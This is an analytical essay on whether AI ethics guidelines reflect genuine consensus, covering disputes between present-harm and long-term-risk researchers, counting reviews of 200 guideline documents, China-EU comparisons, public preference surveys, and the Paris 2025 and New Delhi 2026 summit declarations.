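Researchers who worry about AI are a test of whether people can share rules without sharing reasons. Some study existing harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes critical scholars who stress surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers, and who reject speculation about the future. Others worry mainly that people will lose control of much more powerful systems, which could lead to human extinction.

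The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI models. More than 30,000 people signed it. Several researchers who study present harms objected that the letter drew attention away from what companies were already doing and toward speculative dangers.

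Two years earlier, Stix and Maas (2021) had proposed in *Bridging the Gap* that the two groups make incompletely theorised agreements on particular policies and set aside their dispute about which risks matter most. They think this is appropriate when the underlying disagreement looks impossible to settle soon and the practical problem is urgent. They give four areas in which both groups could want the same policy.

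| Policy area | A reason from present harms | A reason from long-term risks |
|---|---|---|
| Care in publishing research that others could misuse | Criminals could exploit it, or people could use it against vulnerable groups | Developers may one day publish dangerously advanced systems |
| Global rules on military AI | Automated weapons threaten people now | Military uses may become more disruptive as AI improves |
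| Protecting public debate from AI-made disinformation | Voters need reliable information | A society that cannot tell what is true will handle later dangers badly |
| Limits on systems that covertly shape behaviour | Companies and governments manipulate people | One generation could fix its values in place permanently |

They explain some of these reasons in more detail than others, and they leave the reasons for military rules implicit.

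Stix and Maas's case for cooperation rests partly on history. In the 1970s, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on standards for experiments that recombined DNA, which helped start an informed public discussion. Scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War kept to a few concrete goals, and their ideas helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to influence policy. Three selected cases cannot show that unity causes success. Agreements can also end, as the treaty did after the United States left it in 2002, when the Soviet Union had already collapsed. Rawls would have expected this of a truce.

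Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement may be brittle, because the parties never worked out where it ends and may discover too late that they disagree about a new kind of system. It may also close debate, since two groups that settle quickly on policy X may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. Stix and Maas therefore treat these agreements as stopgaps. They also admit that proposing one takes a position, since some people deny that AI policy is urgent or that the underlying dispute is intractable.

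Stix and Maas consider a vague agreement the worst outcome. If the two groups agree only that developers should act responsibly, they stop arguing without gaining any policy. Stix and Maas want agreement on specific measures, such as a certification scheme that names the safety tests a product must pass.

### Working across the divide

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), think the picture of two camps is part of the problem. People disagree on many separate questions, such as whether companies hold too much power and whether anyone should be free to download the best models, and many people fit neither stereotype. There are still substantial differences. Researchers of long-term risk generally think it more likely that AI will escape human control, and their work tends to aim at the good of the greatest number, including future generations, while researchers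 of present harms tend to give priority to people who are already badly off.

Bristow and colleagues make five suggestions. Institutions can give different teams responsibility for different concerns. The two sides can work on joint projects. They can test disputed factual claims, for instance by measuring whether attention to one set of risks takes money from the other. Individuals can say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Developers can ask the public for input on some decisions.

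Testing claims is nearly the opposite of what Stix and Maas recommend, since it means confronting a disagreement instead of setting it aside. It is the better choice when evidence could settle the matter within a few months, as with whether AI already makes it easier to build a biological weapon. An agreement on policy may be the best that two sides can do when they disagree about whether to help the worst-off now or protect people who do not yet exist, because evidence could not settle that question in so short a time.

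Some of the joint projects that Bristow and colleagues cite look like incompletely theorised agreements in practice. They include open letters in which signatories asked the European Union to cover general-purpose models in its AI Act, called for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, both sexual and other kinds, and sought legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. These requests were fairly specific. The pause letter's request was too, but its signatories justified the pause with one side's fears, and much of the criticism was about that justification. Campaigners who want agreement without shared reasons would do well to leave their own reasons out of the text.

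### Who counts as reasonable?

Rawls limited his consensus to reasonable views. Habermas and Mouffe object that this limit already takes sides. It could also make agreement too easy, because a majority can call anyone who objects unreasonable. Rawls's standard concerns conduct more than belief. Reasonable people propose terms that others could accept, keep to them if others do, and recognise that honest people may disagree. A devout Catholic and an atheist can both meet this standard, but a company would fail it if it wanted a right to appeal against its bank's automated decisions while refusing its own customers the same right.

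That is a better standard than "whatever liberals believe", but somebody still has to apply it. In a democracy, citizens can argue about the answer and change their government. For an AI system with users all over the world, the developer usually decides. Gabriel asks whether a system that learns ethics from human behaviour should ignore sociopaths and fundamentalists, but he does not say who should sort people into those groups. He also wants AI to resist oppressive practices even where most of a society supports them. I think he is right, but it means some people will live under principles they have not endorsed, which the search for consensus was supposed to avoid.

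Some theories are even more demanding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers the requirement that AI systems follow standards justified to each person on grounds "that none can reasonably reject". It also raises the worry that people may never agree on such standards.

The quarrel between AI researchers shows how hard it can be to apply any of these standards. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers who study present harms trace their opponents' ideas to eugenics, while some on the other side have dismissed research on bias as political "pet issues". People who think this of each other will not readily accept that the other side is reasonable. Sunstein's approach has an advantage here because two groups can support the same law without vouching for each other's motives. But it also admits people who have joined for selfish reasons and may leave when it suits them.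 Stricter entry rules should make an agreement last longer, but they exclude more people.

### Hard cases

People use the reasons behind a rule to decide how to extend it to cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a law protects rare species, and biologists find a rare beetle that yields no medicine and plays no important part in its ecosystem. Protecting it would block a new hospital. Those who believe in duties to nature may still want to save the beetle. Those who supported the law for the sake of medicine or stable ecosystems have no reason to, and the law may not specify whose reason should prevail.

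The agreement on publishing AI research could break down in the same way. Both groups may support caution with research that helps criminals. But if a company cites caution as its reason for not letting outsiders examine a model, someone who fears dangerous technology may approve, while someone who wants to check the model for racial bias will not.

Principles that people endorse for moral reasons are more stable in one way, because people don't abandon them as soon as they become inconvenient. But they can be just as unclear. People already dispute what fairness means, and Gabriel adds the question of whether it concerns only how a system makes decisions or also who gains and loses from the technology. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* raises a similar difficulty for AI systems that developers train on written principles, where it is often unclear whether an answer upholds a principle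 or what the system should do when two principles conflict.

An agreement can survive hard cases if it names a court or regulator to decide them and sets a date for reviewing the rule, much like Mushkani's provisional consensus. A review date would also partly address Stix and Maas's worry about closing debate. Countries, though, may have no court that they all accept.

### Concerns outside the overlap

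For Rawls, people can keep the values that fall outside an overlapping consensus and pursue them in churches, associations and ordinary politics. A community that thinks work is sacred can keep its shops closed on Sunday, though it cannot write that belief into the constitution.

Bristow and colleagues' first suggestion applies the same idea to AI. If one government team works on discrimination and another on catastrophic accidents, neither concern needs a place on a single short list. Stix and Maas similarly accept that some projects will matter to only one group and do not want the groups to merge.

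Another institution can address a concern that is left off a shared list of AI principles. An energy regulator, for example, can limit the electricity that data centres use even if the list never mentions sustainability. But this works only if the other institution exists, has authority over AI and has enough money to use that authority. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers of present harms complain that long-term risks attract a disproportionate share of funding and political attention, although the other side disputes this. If the complaint is right, giving each concern its own team could leave one team with very few staff.

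The choice of values in an AI system is harder to divide among institutions. A citizen can belong to a church and a trade union as well as a state, but a person who applies for a job through an automated hiring system deals only with that system. If its designers left out dignity because it was not on the shared list, no other institution will correct the omission while the system sorts applications. A court might do so later, if the applicant finds out what happened and the law allows a challenge.

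## Is the agreement in the documents real?

People can support one rule for different reasons, as Rawls and Sunstein hoped, but it has to be the same rule. The word "fairness" may mean different things in two documents, or it may have been copied from one to the other. Counting the documents that call for fairness would show agreement in either case.

### Two hundred guidelines

In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues said that earlier reviews had used too few documents and favoured well-known ones. They started from two public collections, 167 documents kept by the research group AlgorithmWatch and 90 from the Linking AI Principles project. They removed duplicates and searched the web for more documents in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. This gave them 200 documents from 37 countries, dating from 2014 to 2022 according to Lab Manager's *Researchers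 Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*.

Each team member read a share of the documents, and one member then checked everyone's work. They merged similar principles, keeping a separate heading only if it had more than ten mentions and did not fit under another. Seventeen headings remained:

- accountability
- beneficence and non-maleficence
- children's and adolescents' rights
- dignity and human rights
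- diversity and inclusion
- freedom, autonomy, democratic values and technological sovereignty
- education
- human-centredness
- intellectual property
- justice and fairness
- labour rights
- cooperation, fair competition and open source
- privacy
- reliability, safety and security
- sustainability
- transparency
- truthfulness

The five most common principles were familiar ones: reliability and safety (78% of the documents), privacy (137 documents, or 68.5%), transparency, fairness and accountability. The top five were the same in Europe and North America. In Asia, beneficence and non-maleficence (74%) ranked above accountability (70%), which came sixth. Governments mentioned transparency most often (89.5%), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil society groups fairness (88.2%), all of which are in the overall top five.

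The convergence that Jobin and colleagues saw in 2019 therefore held up in a sample more than twice as large, although the two samples probably share many documents. This is strong evidence of a shared vocabulary.

The agreement is weaker as evidence about values, partly because of the merged headings. The heading that begins with freedom also includes "technological sovereignty", a country's ability to supply its own technology. A document in favour of keeping citizens free from interference and one in favour of a national chip industry could both count towards that heading.

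Corrêa and colleagues also found that documents define the same principle differently. The Internet Society's paper links fairness to economic opportunities for everyone, while a set of principles from New Zealand requires only that AI systems "do not unjustly harm". Most documents hold developers accountable for what they build, but some extend accountability to users and even to algorithms. IBM's guide tells designers to follow the values of their "user group", which could differ greatly from the values of the people a system makes decisions about.

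The ranking also changed quickly. Transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014, but by 2018 it was the leading concern. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that these shifts may reflect events like the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm used Facebook data to target political advertising, and the first death caused by a self-driving car. Concern prompted by the news can still be sincere, because people often notice a value only when somebody violates it. But 61 of the 200 documents date from 2018, so the ranking depends heavily on one year's news and is a poor guide to lasting priorities.

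### Who wrote the guidelines

The United States produced 58 of the 200 documents, the United Kingdom 24 and Germany 20. Western Europe and North America together account for 132, or 66%, though the paper's text gives this share as "a third". Seven documents came from Latin America and one from Africa. India produced one and China 11, although Chinese researchers published more AI papers than American researchers did in 2019.

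The authors were a narrow group within these countries too. Governments and private companies each wrote 24% of the documents. Only a third of the documents name their authors, and software classified 66% of those authors as male based on their names. This figure is approximate because the software makes mistakes and cannot identify people who are neither male nor female. AI in healthcare may affect nearly anyone, but six of the eight healthcare guidelines reviewed in *AI Through Ethical Lenses* came from high-income countries, and the other two came from intergovernmental organisations.

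A lopsided sample can make a principle look more widely shared than it is. Suppose that 90% of the documents from Western Europe and North America mention a principle, but only 30% of those from elsewhere do. If 66% of the sample comes from the first group, about 70% of all the documents mention the principle (0.66 × 90% + 0.34 × 30%), and a reviewer would call it common ground. But only about one person in seven lives in Europe or North America, so if the same percentages described people's opinions, about 39% of the world would support the principle.

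Even a sample with the right number of documents from each country would only describe what the authors think. A woman denied a bank loan because of an algorithm had no part in writing her government's AI strategy, and the official who wrote it may never need such a loan.

None of this shows that the people missing from the sample disagree. Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states have data protection and privacy laws, so concern for privacy exists in countries absent from their sample. A search for AI guidelines is likely to miss that concern because it is expressed there in legislation. Still, the sample leaves the views of most of the world unknown, so "global consensus" is too strong a description of its findings.

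Authors also read one another's work. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* reviewed Chinese academic papers and found 110 that referred to ethical guidelines, of which more than half cited European ones. Only 28 cited guidelines from the Chinese government, while 37 cited the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A Chinese scholar may cite a European guideline because it is persuasive or well known, or to criticise it. If Chinese and European lists now share a vocabulary, borrowing explains at least some of the overlap.

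### Agreeing on words that commit nobody

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) asked early on whether the overlap between lists of principles was a deep consensus that many groups had reached independently, or a shallow one among groups that had "read similar papers".

They also argued that principles win support because they are abstract. Nearly every list says that AI should benefit humanity. People of any political outlook can sign such phrases, they wrote, "exactly because they carry with them few if any real commitments". Fairness has more content, but people who endorse it still disagree about what is fair. Decades earlier, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert had made the same complaint about medical ethics, objecting that its principle of justice does not tell anyone what is just.

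The disagreement appears when people have to apply the principles and find that they conflict. When Google DeepMind worked with London's Royal Free Hospital on the early diagnosis of kidney injury, for example, the project's medical purpose conflicted with the privacy of patients' records. A list that names both privacy and the common good does not settle how much of one to give up for the other. Whittlestone and colleagues conclude that such lists can make a debate look settled when it has only been postponed.

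Their medical example starts with the UK House of Lords AI committee, which called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. But some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors and may be unable to give such an explanation.

Suppose a hospital has endorsed both explainability and beneficence, and must choose between two systems for detecting a serious disease. Of every 1,000 patients who have the disease, an opaque system finds 950 and an explainable one finds 900. If the hospital takes explainability to rule out opaque systems, it must use the explainable one and miss 50 more patients. If it takes explainability to mean telling patients what the system is for, how often it errs and who is responsible for it, it could use the opaque one. Either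 way, the hospital would count as a supporter of both principles.

Fairness can complicate the choice further. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to an ethnic minority that was poorly represented in the opaque system's training data.

| | Opaque system finds | Explainable system finds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minority patients | 80 | 90 |
| 900 other patients | 870 | 810 |
| All 1,000 patients | 950 | 900 |

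Someone who thinks fairness means equal accuracy for every group will reject the opaque system, while someone who thinks it means giving each missed patient equal weight will choose it, because it misses fewer people. The opaque system's errors may also be harder to notice, since doctors cannot see what it relies on.

Whittlestone and colleagues think some of these conflicts are temporary. Researchers may find ways to explain accurate systems, and in this example better data on minority patients would help. Meanwhile, the hospital has to choose one of the systems it has, or wait and leave patients without either.

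They also accept that everyone involved might agree to use an unexplained system if it were accurate enough. People who have signed a vague principle may also agree about a particular case. The argument shows that agreement on words does not guarantee agreement on decisions, but a handful of examples cannot show how often people who agree on the words disagree on the decisions.

### China and Europe

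Shared words may hide different values, and comparing China with the European Union is a good way to check. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compared the eight principles of a Chinese government committee with the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group. Both texts promote privacy, fairness, safety and transparency, so a review that counted shared terms would find considerable overlap. In Fung and Etienne's reading, however, the details differ a good deal.

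| Principle | European text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Protects personal data from both companies and the state | Protects personal data from companies and malicious outsiders, while the state keeps access |
| Fairness | Protects people in particular groups, such as those defined by gender, ethnicity or disability | Aims to upgrade all industries, reduce gaps between regions and prevent data monopolies |
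| Discrimination | AI "must be fair" | Developers should eliminate discrimination "as much as possible" |
| Transparency | A requirement | Something to improve continuously |

Fung and Etienne trace these differences to Confucian ideas of virtuous government on one side and to the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarianism on the other. This explanation is more speculative. Two documents cannot represent two civilisations, and the surveys Fung and Etienne cite on Chinese citizens' trust in their government come from a country where criticising it can be dangerous. The differences in wording do not depend on the explanation, and any reader can check them.

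Fung and Etienne conclude that the two sets of principles are complementary, that countries should adopt them together, and that they reflect values "universal in their core". A country can adopt both on fairness, because a government can protect disabled people and also reduce the gap between rich and poor regions. But it can't adopt both on privacy, because keeping personal data from the state, as the European text requires, means taking Europe's side on the main point of difference.

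They also find common ground in science, since AI researchers everywhere learn the same methods and often study abroad. In a sample of authors from one leading AI conference, nearly 30% had undergraduate degrees from China, and more than half had graduate degrees from the United States. Shared training may help engineers agree on how to measure a system's errors, but it has little bearing on whether the police should be able to read a citizen's messages.

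Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, is more optimistic and reports "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity". The evidence comes from the Linking AI Principles database, which holds more than 100 documents from governments, companies and research bodies around the world. Younas picked ten recurring themes from the project's list of keywords, including fairness, privacy, sustainability and dignity, but does not count how many documents contain each theme or compare their definitions. Corrêa and colleagues also used this database as one of their two main sources, so the two studies are not independent evidence of convergence.

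Younas uses the term "cultural co-genesis" for the idea that cultures create ethical values together by engaging with one another. On this view, borrowing between documents is evidence of real exchange between cultures, whereas Whittlestone and colleagues would suspect a shallow consensus. Borrowing alone cannot show which is right, because people may adopt an idea from abroad and come to believe in it sincerely, or they may copy a phrase because international readers expect it.

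The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Younas looked at which themes recur in a large collection, while Fung and Etienne looked at what two texts require under each theme. Younas accepts that fairness may mean equity in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third, and requires only that all of them recognise it as an ethical question worth addressing together. Agreement on a list of topics is useful for setting a meeting's agenda, but calling it "deep" overstates it.

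The papers disagree about what separates moral traditions. Fung and Etienne hold that people with different moral doctrines differ mainly over which questions to ask. If so, a shared list of questions would be either a major achievement or a sign that people from one tradition had chosen the questions for everyone. The second explanation fits at least as well, given where most of the documents were written.

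Rawls's overlapping consensus is a stricter test, because a shared principle has to require the same conduct from everyone. A Confucian and a Kantian who both want to stop an employer from rejecting applicants for being women have an overlapping consensus on that point. Two governments don't have one on privacy if one keeps access to its citizens' data and the other gives it up, even if both use the word "privacy".

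### What the public ranks highest

Surveys can reach people who never write guidelines. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues recruited a sample of 743 people that matched the US population on characteristics such as age, race and income, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks such as labelling data for AI), and 175 people who work on AI. After they removed those who failed attention checks, the groups had 516, 607 and 140 people respectively.

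Participants chose the five most important values from a list of 12, taken mostly from published guidelines. They also rated values in four scenarios and said which should take priority when two conflicted.

In the representative sample, 76% put safety in their top five, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers largely agreed, though fewer of them chose accountability. AI practitioners chose fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. But in the scenarios, practitioners rated the values as less important on average.

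Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning explains about 27% of the difference over fairness, as 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample. Women and black respondents tended to rate the values as more important than others did, and both groups were underrepresented among the practitioners. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance.

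The three groups agreed on how to resolve several conflicts. Majorities put privacy before performance, and safety before transparency. The preference for safety over transparency was strongest in the medical scenario, so many respondents might accept the hospital's opaque system if it were safer. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Across all the groups, people favoured performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations, and fairness for bank loans and advertising.

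The survey covered only Americans, and the researchers found most of the practitioners through Twitter. It also came out before ChatGPT made AI familiar to hundreds of millions of people. Researchers still use it as a reference point. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compares the priorities of language models with those of the survey's samples, and *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) uses the survey's descriptions of values to study people who build AI agents.

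For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 829 people online in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants imagined seeing a doctor, applying for a loan or attending a class. In each of eleven rounds, they chose between two AI systems, each displaying four of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in documents. The researchers then estimated how much each principle added to a system's appeal.

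The table compares the resulting order with the order in Jobin and colleagues' count. The last column, calculated from the study's estimates, gives the chance that a participant would pick a system with that principle over an otherwise identical system with solidarity instead.

| Principle | Rank among users | Rank in documents | Chosen over solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 5 | 56% |
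| Justice and fairness | 2 | 2 | 54% |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 54% |
| Trust | 4 | 8 | 54% |
| Non-maleficence | 5 | 3= | 54% |
| Responsibility | 6 | 3= | 53% |
| Dignity | 7 | 10 | 52% |
| Beneficence | 8 | 6 | 52% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 9 | 7 | 51% |
| Sustainability | 10 | 9 | 50% |
| Solidarity | 11 | 11 | 50% |

The two orders are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. This is the best evidence here that the documents reflect more than their authors' interests. It also counts somewhat against critics of the counting reviews, since users ranked freedom and sustainability low as well. But a principle's popularity with users doesn't establish how important it is, and neither does its frequency in the documents.

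The preferences were weak, however. Even privacy beat solidarity only 56% to 44%. Carroll and colleagues put 47% of participants in a group they call "ethically disengaged", which showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Choices also differed by country and setting. Avoiding harm mattered more in medicine than elsewhere, and fairness came first for loans. Participants could choose only among principles already in the documents, so the study could not reveal a concern that all the documents had left out.

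Professionals' priorities depend on the setting too. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) asked software developers to choose five of eight principles for AI tools that help with their own work. Reliability and safety was the most common choice, at 85%, followed by privacy and security at 77%. Only 32% chose fairness. That looks like the opposite of what Jakesch and colleagues found among AI practitioners, but a tool that fixes code has fewer chances to treat anyone unfairly than one that approves loans.

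Together, the surveys suggest that many people recognise the principles on the usual lists, but rank them differently depending on who they are and what the system does. The surveys provide less evidence about what people take the principles to mean. Jakesch and colleagues gave everyone the same short definitions, and acknowledge that they did not explore how different groups understood them.

### Same principles, same cases

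A better test would be to give different groups the same principles and have them decide the same cases. Researchers have done something similar with AI models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 chatbot responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% of the responses non-compliant, compared with 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5% for o3.

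The models' agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each verdict was pass or fail, two models agreed on about 72% of the responses, compared with 52% by chance. The researchers examined the disputes and found that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not oversights. In one case, the models disagreed about whether deliberately leaving out relevant information breaks a rule about being factual.

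*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes treating this kind of disagreement as a measure of how much the written principles leave open, without assuming that any of the judges is wrong. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes work by Buyl and colleagues, who found that the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer in a large share of the examples that developers use to train models to behave well. But human annotators sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles favoured the same answer.

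A study could ask patients, doctors, developers and officials in several countries to decide cases about diagnosis, loans and hiring. Half would read a list of principles first. If those who had read the list agreed with one another no more than the others did, the principles would be contributing little to agreement. The researchers would also need to measure disagreement within each country. If a German and a Chinese participant disagreed no more often than two Germans did, nationality would not explain much of the disagreement.

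Participants should give reasons as well, because groups that cite fairness in support of opposite decisions share only the word.

The choice of cases would affect the result. Nearly everyone would condemn a system that rejects all women, so a study full of such cases would find broad consensus, while a study of dilemmas would find very little. Researchers would avoid both problems by drawing cases at random from the decisions that hospitals, banks and employers face. The answers could then be useful in practice, because *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing an AI system's written principles with human decisions on particular cases, drawn from many cultures, to show what the principles mean.

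## Does wider agreement mean weaker content?

Governments that negotiate a joint declaration have to settle their differences, unlike people who write separate documents. Each government can refuse to sign until the others remove a clause it dislikes. Rudschies and colleagues fear that a search for consensus therefore ends in the lowest common denominator. If they are right, a declaration should get weaker as more parties join.

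Simple arithmetic supports the fear that wider agreement means weaker content. Suppose a text keeps only the clauses that every party accepts, and each party independently has a 99% chance of accepting any given clause. A clause then has about a 56% chance (0.99⁵⁸) of surviving among 58 parties, and about a 41% chance among 88. If each party's chance of accepting is only 95%, the figures are about 5% and 1%. But governments do not decide independently, because allies tend to take the same side. They also bargain, so a government may accept a clause it dislikes in return for one it wants.

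A declaration can be weak because it omits topics, describes them vaguely or requires little of its signatories. These weaknesses do not always occur together. For example, a declaration may cover many topics without committing its signatories to anything.

### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign its closing statement, according to Business Standard (2025). But the United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the declaration from the next summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026.

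Sources count endorsers differently. For Paris, Business Standard gives 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union. The list published with the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also numbers 58 countries, but it includes Estonia twice, which leaves 57. It also names international bodies, campaign groups, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. For New Delhi, Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts 88 endorsers as of 21 February, described as countries in the headline but as countries and international organisations in the article.

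| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 57 countries, plus organisations; not the US or the UK | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK, China and the EU |
| Rights | AI should be "human rights based"; respect for human rights law, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection | No mention of rights |
| Safety | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy; praise for earlier safety summits; concern about risks to reliable information | AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust; support for "industry-led voluntary measures"; no mention of safety |
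| Sustainability | One of six main priorities; an observatory to track AI's energy use | Energy-efficient systems, because AI's demands on energy and natural resources are growing |
| Inclusion | Smaller digital divides and help for developing countries to build their own capacity | Affordable access to AI for all countries, with training and retraining for workers |
| Initiatives | A platform for public interest AI, founded by nine countries; observatories on energy and jobs; support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Ten platforms, guides and sets of principles, eight of them labelled voluntary |

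The wider agreement is clearly weaker on rights and safety. The New Delhi endorsers recognised the importance of "security", which usually means protecting a system from attack, but left open whether an AI system could do harm without being attacked. They also stressed that their declaration did not bind them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in it and once in the Paris statement, where it describes promises made at earlier summits.

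More surprisingly, the New Delhi declaration does not mention transparency, privacy, fairness or accountability, the principles that the counting reviews found almost everywhere. The Paris statement includes only one of the four, transparency. So the principles that most documents mention are a poor guide to what governments will put in a joint text. The governments may still agree on these principles. Many have privacy laws, and may see no reason to repeat at a summit what they have already enacted.

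The New Delhi declaration does better on access. It opens with the idea that humanity should share the benefits of AI, and it covers affordable connectivity, open-source applications, research infrastructure and skills. Poorer countries have good reason to put these first, because a right to appeal against an AI system's decision is of little use in a town without reliable internet. Solidarity was the rarest principle in Jobin and colleagues' review, so a declaration largely about sharing arguably restores a concern that was often omitted.

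The declaration is weak even on sharing, the subject it covers best, because the endorsers did not specify any money, computing power or technology that rich countries would hand over. They "take note of" most of the new initiatives, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without approving or rejecting it.

The Paris statement was not very strict either. Its signatories reported that they had "discussed" AI and energy, recognised various needs and looked forward to further meetings. As at the earlier summits, they considered only civil uses of AI, leaving out the military systems where ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought cooperation was most important. The strongest commitment in the statement came from nine countries, including Kenya, Chile, Germany and India, which founded the platform for public interest AI. The other signatories did not have to contribute. A widely signed statement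 can therefore include a stronger commitment by fewer countries, so the least willing signatory does not limit what the others can commit to.

### The parties that joined

About thirty more parties endorsed the New Delhi text than the Paris one, but this does not show that wider support weakened it. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted in 2021, has far more adherents than either, yet human rights and dignity are central to it. Only 28 countries and the EU backed the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit in 2023, and it also mentions human rights.

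The identity of the parties fits the pattern better. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It signed at Bletchley in 2023, under President Biden, but not in Paris in 2025. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The change of government therefore explains much of why the United States signed a text that named human rights in 2023 but did not sign one in 2025.

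A change of government cannot explain why the United States and the United Kingdom refused one text and endorsed the other, because each had the same government at both summits. For the United States, the obvious reason is the content, since the New Delhi declaration contains little that an opponent of regulation would mind.

The British case is odder. The government said in 2025 that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Yet it signed the New Delhi statement, which is vaguer on governance and mentions security only in general terms. The government may have had other reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, or ministers may have decided that staying out a second time would be worse than signing a text that imposed no obligations. In either case, the UK's refusal is poor evidence that the Paris statement was too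 demanding.

The host also influences the text. The 27 EU member states made up nearly half of the countries on the Paris list, and a French summit was likely to produce a text familiar to Europeans. India's government chose the impact of AI on development as its theme for New Delhi and built the declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, that reflect it. But India had co-chaired the Paris summit and signed a statement that mentioned human rights, so its government evidently found the phrase acceptable. It is unclear from the declaration alone whether the hosts dropped the phrase because they had other priorities or because they wanted the United States to sign.

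### Adding concerns instead of dropping them

Bargaining can also make an agreement broader. Suppose three states are negotiating over two clauses, one protecting human rights and one sharing technology with poorer countries. The table shows how much each state values each clause. Under the softer rights clause, states agree only to "consider" rights.

| | Firm rights clause | Softer rights clause | Technology clause | Firm rights + technology | Softer rights + technology |
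|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| State 2 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| State 3 | −6 | −1 | 2 | −4 | 1 |

If States 1 and 2 vote on each clause separately and both must agree, as the intersection rule requires, neither the firm rights clause nor the technology clause survives, because each has one opponent. If they vote on the two clauses together, each state gains 4 and both sign, so the trade keeps both clauses at full strength.

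State 3 changes the result because it loses 4 from the package with firm rights and so refuses it. All three states gain from the package with softer rights, which covers the same two topics but requires less. Adding ten states with State 2's preferences instead of State 3 would not have weakened the rights clause.

State 1 then has to decide whether State 3's signature is worth a drop from 4 to 1. It may be, if State 3 is home to the largest AI companies and the others need its cooperation. If State 3 would ignore the rights clause anyway, State 1's concession gains only another signature.

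The numbers are invented, but the United Nations Human Rights Council produced a text that looks much like such a package. On 6 October 2026 it adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. The legal scholar Yuval Shany describes it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored the resolution, and the Council adopted it without a vote, meaning that no member insisted on one. This is weaker than active support from all 47 members. China and India were members at the time, but the United States was not.

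The resolution covers much more than either summit text. By Shany's account, it refers to:

- discrimination, including profiling
- privacy
- freedom of opinion and expression
- participation in public affairs
- violence and other harm
- labour standards
- the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment
- risks to children, victims of racism and other vulnerable people
- cultural diversity and languages for which AI developers have little data

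It also calls for developing countries to get technology, knowledge, access to open models and a full part in decisions about AI. It therefore includes the main concerns of both Western campaigners for free expression and poorer governments that want technology.

This counts against the idea that very different governments can agree only by dropping whatever just some of them care about. It is less clear that the Council asks much of anyone in the resolution. Most of the boldest language is in the preamble, the part of a UN resolution that gives its background and reasons. There the Council affirms that human dignity and human agency should stay central to AI, and supports transparency, meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies. In the operative paragraphs, which contain the requests, the Council asks states to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to take "appropriate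 measures" against harm. It adds that regulation should take account of different national contexts and capacities. Each of these phrases leaves room for a government to do very little. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

A Council resolution is not legally binding, but this one gains some force from the texts it cites. The Council reaffirmed that international law applies to AI, and the two main human rights covenants bind the states that have ratified them. Although the resolution creates no new duty, a state that accepts it therefore finds it harder to argue that its duty to respect privacy does not cover automated surveillance.

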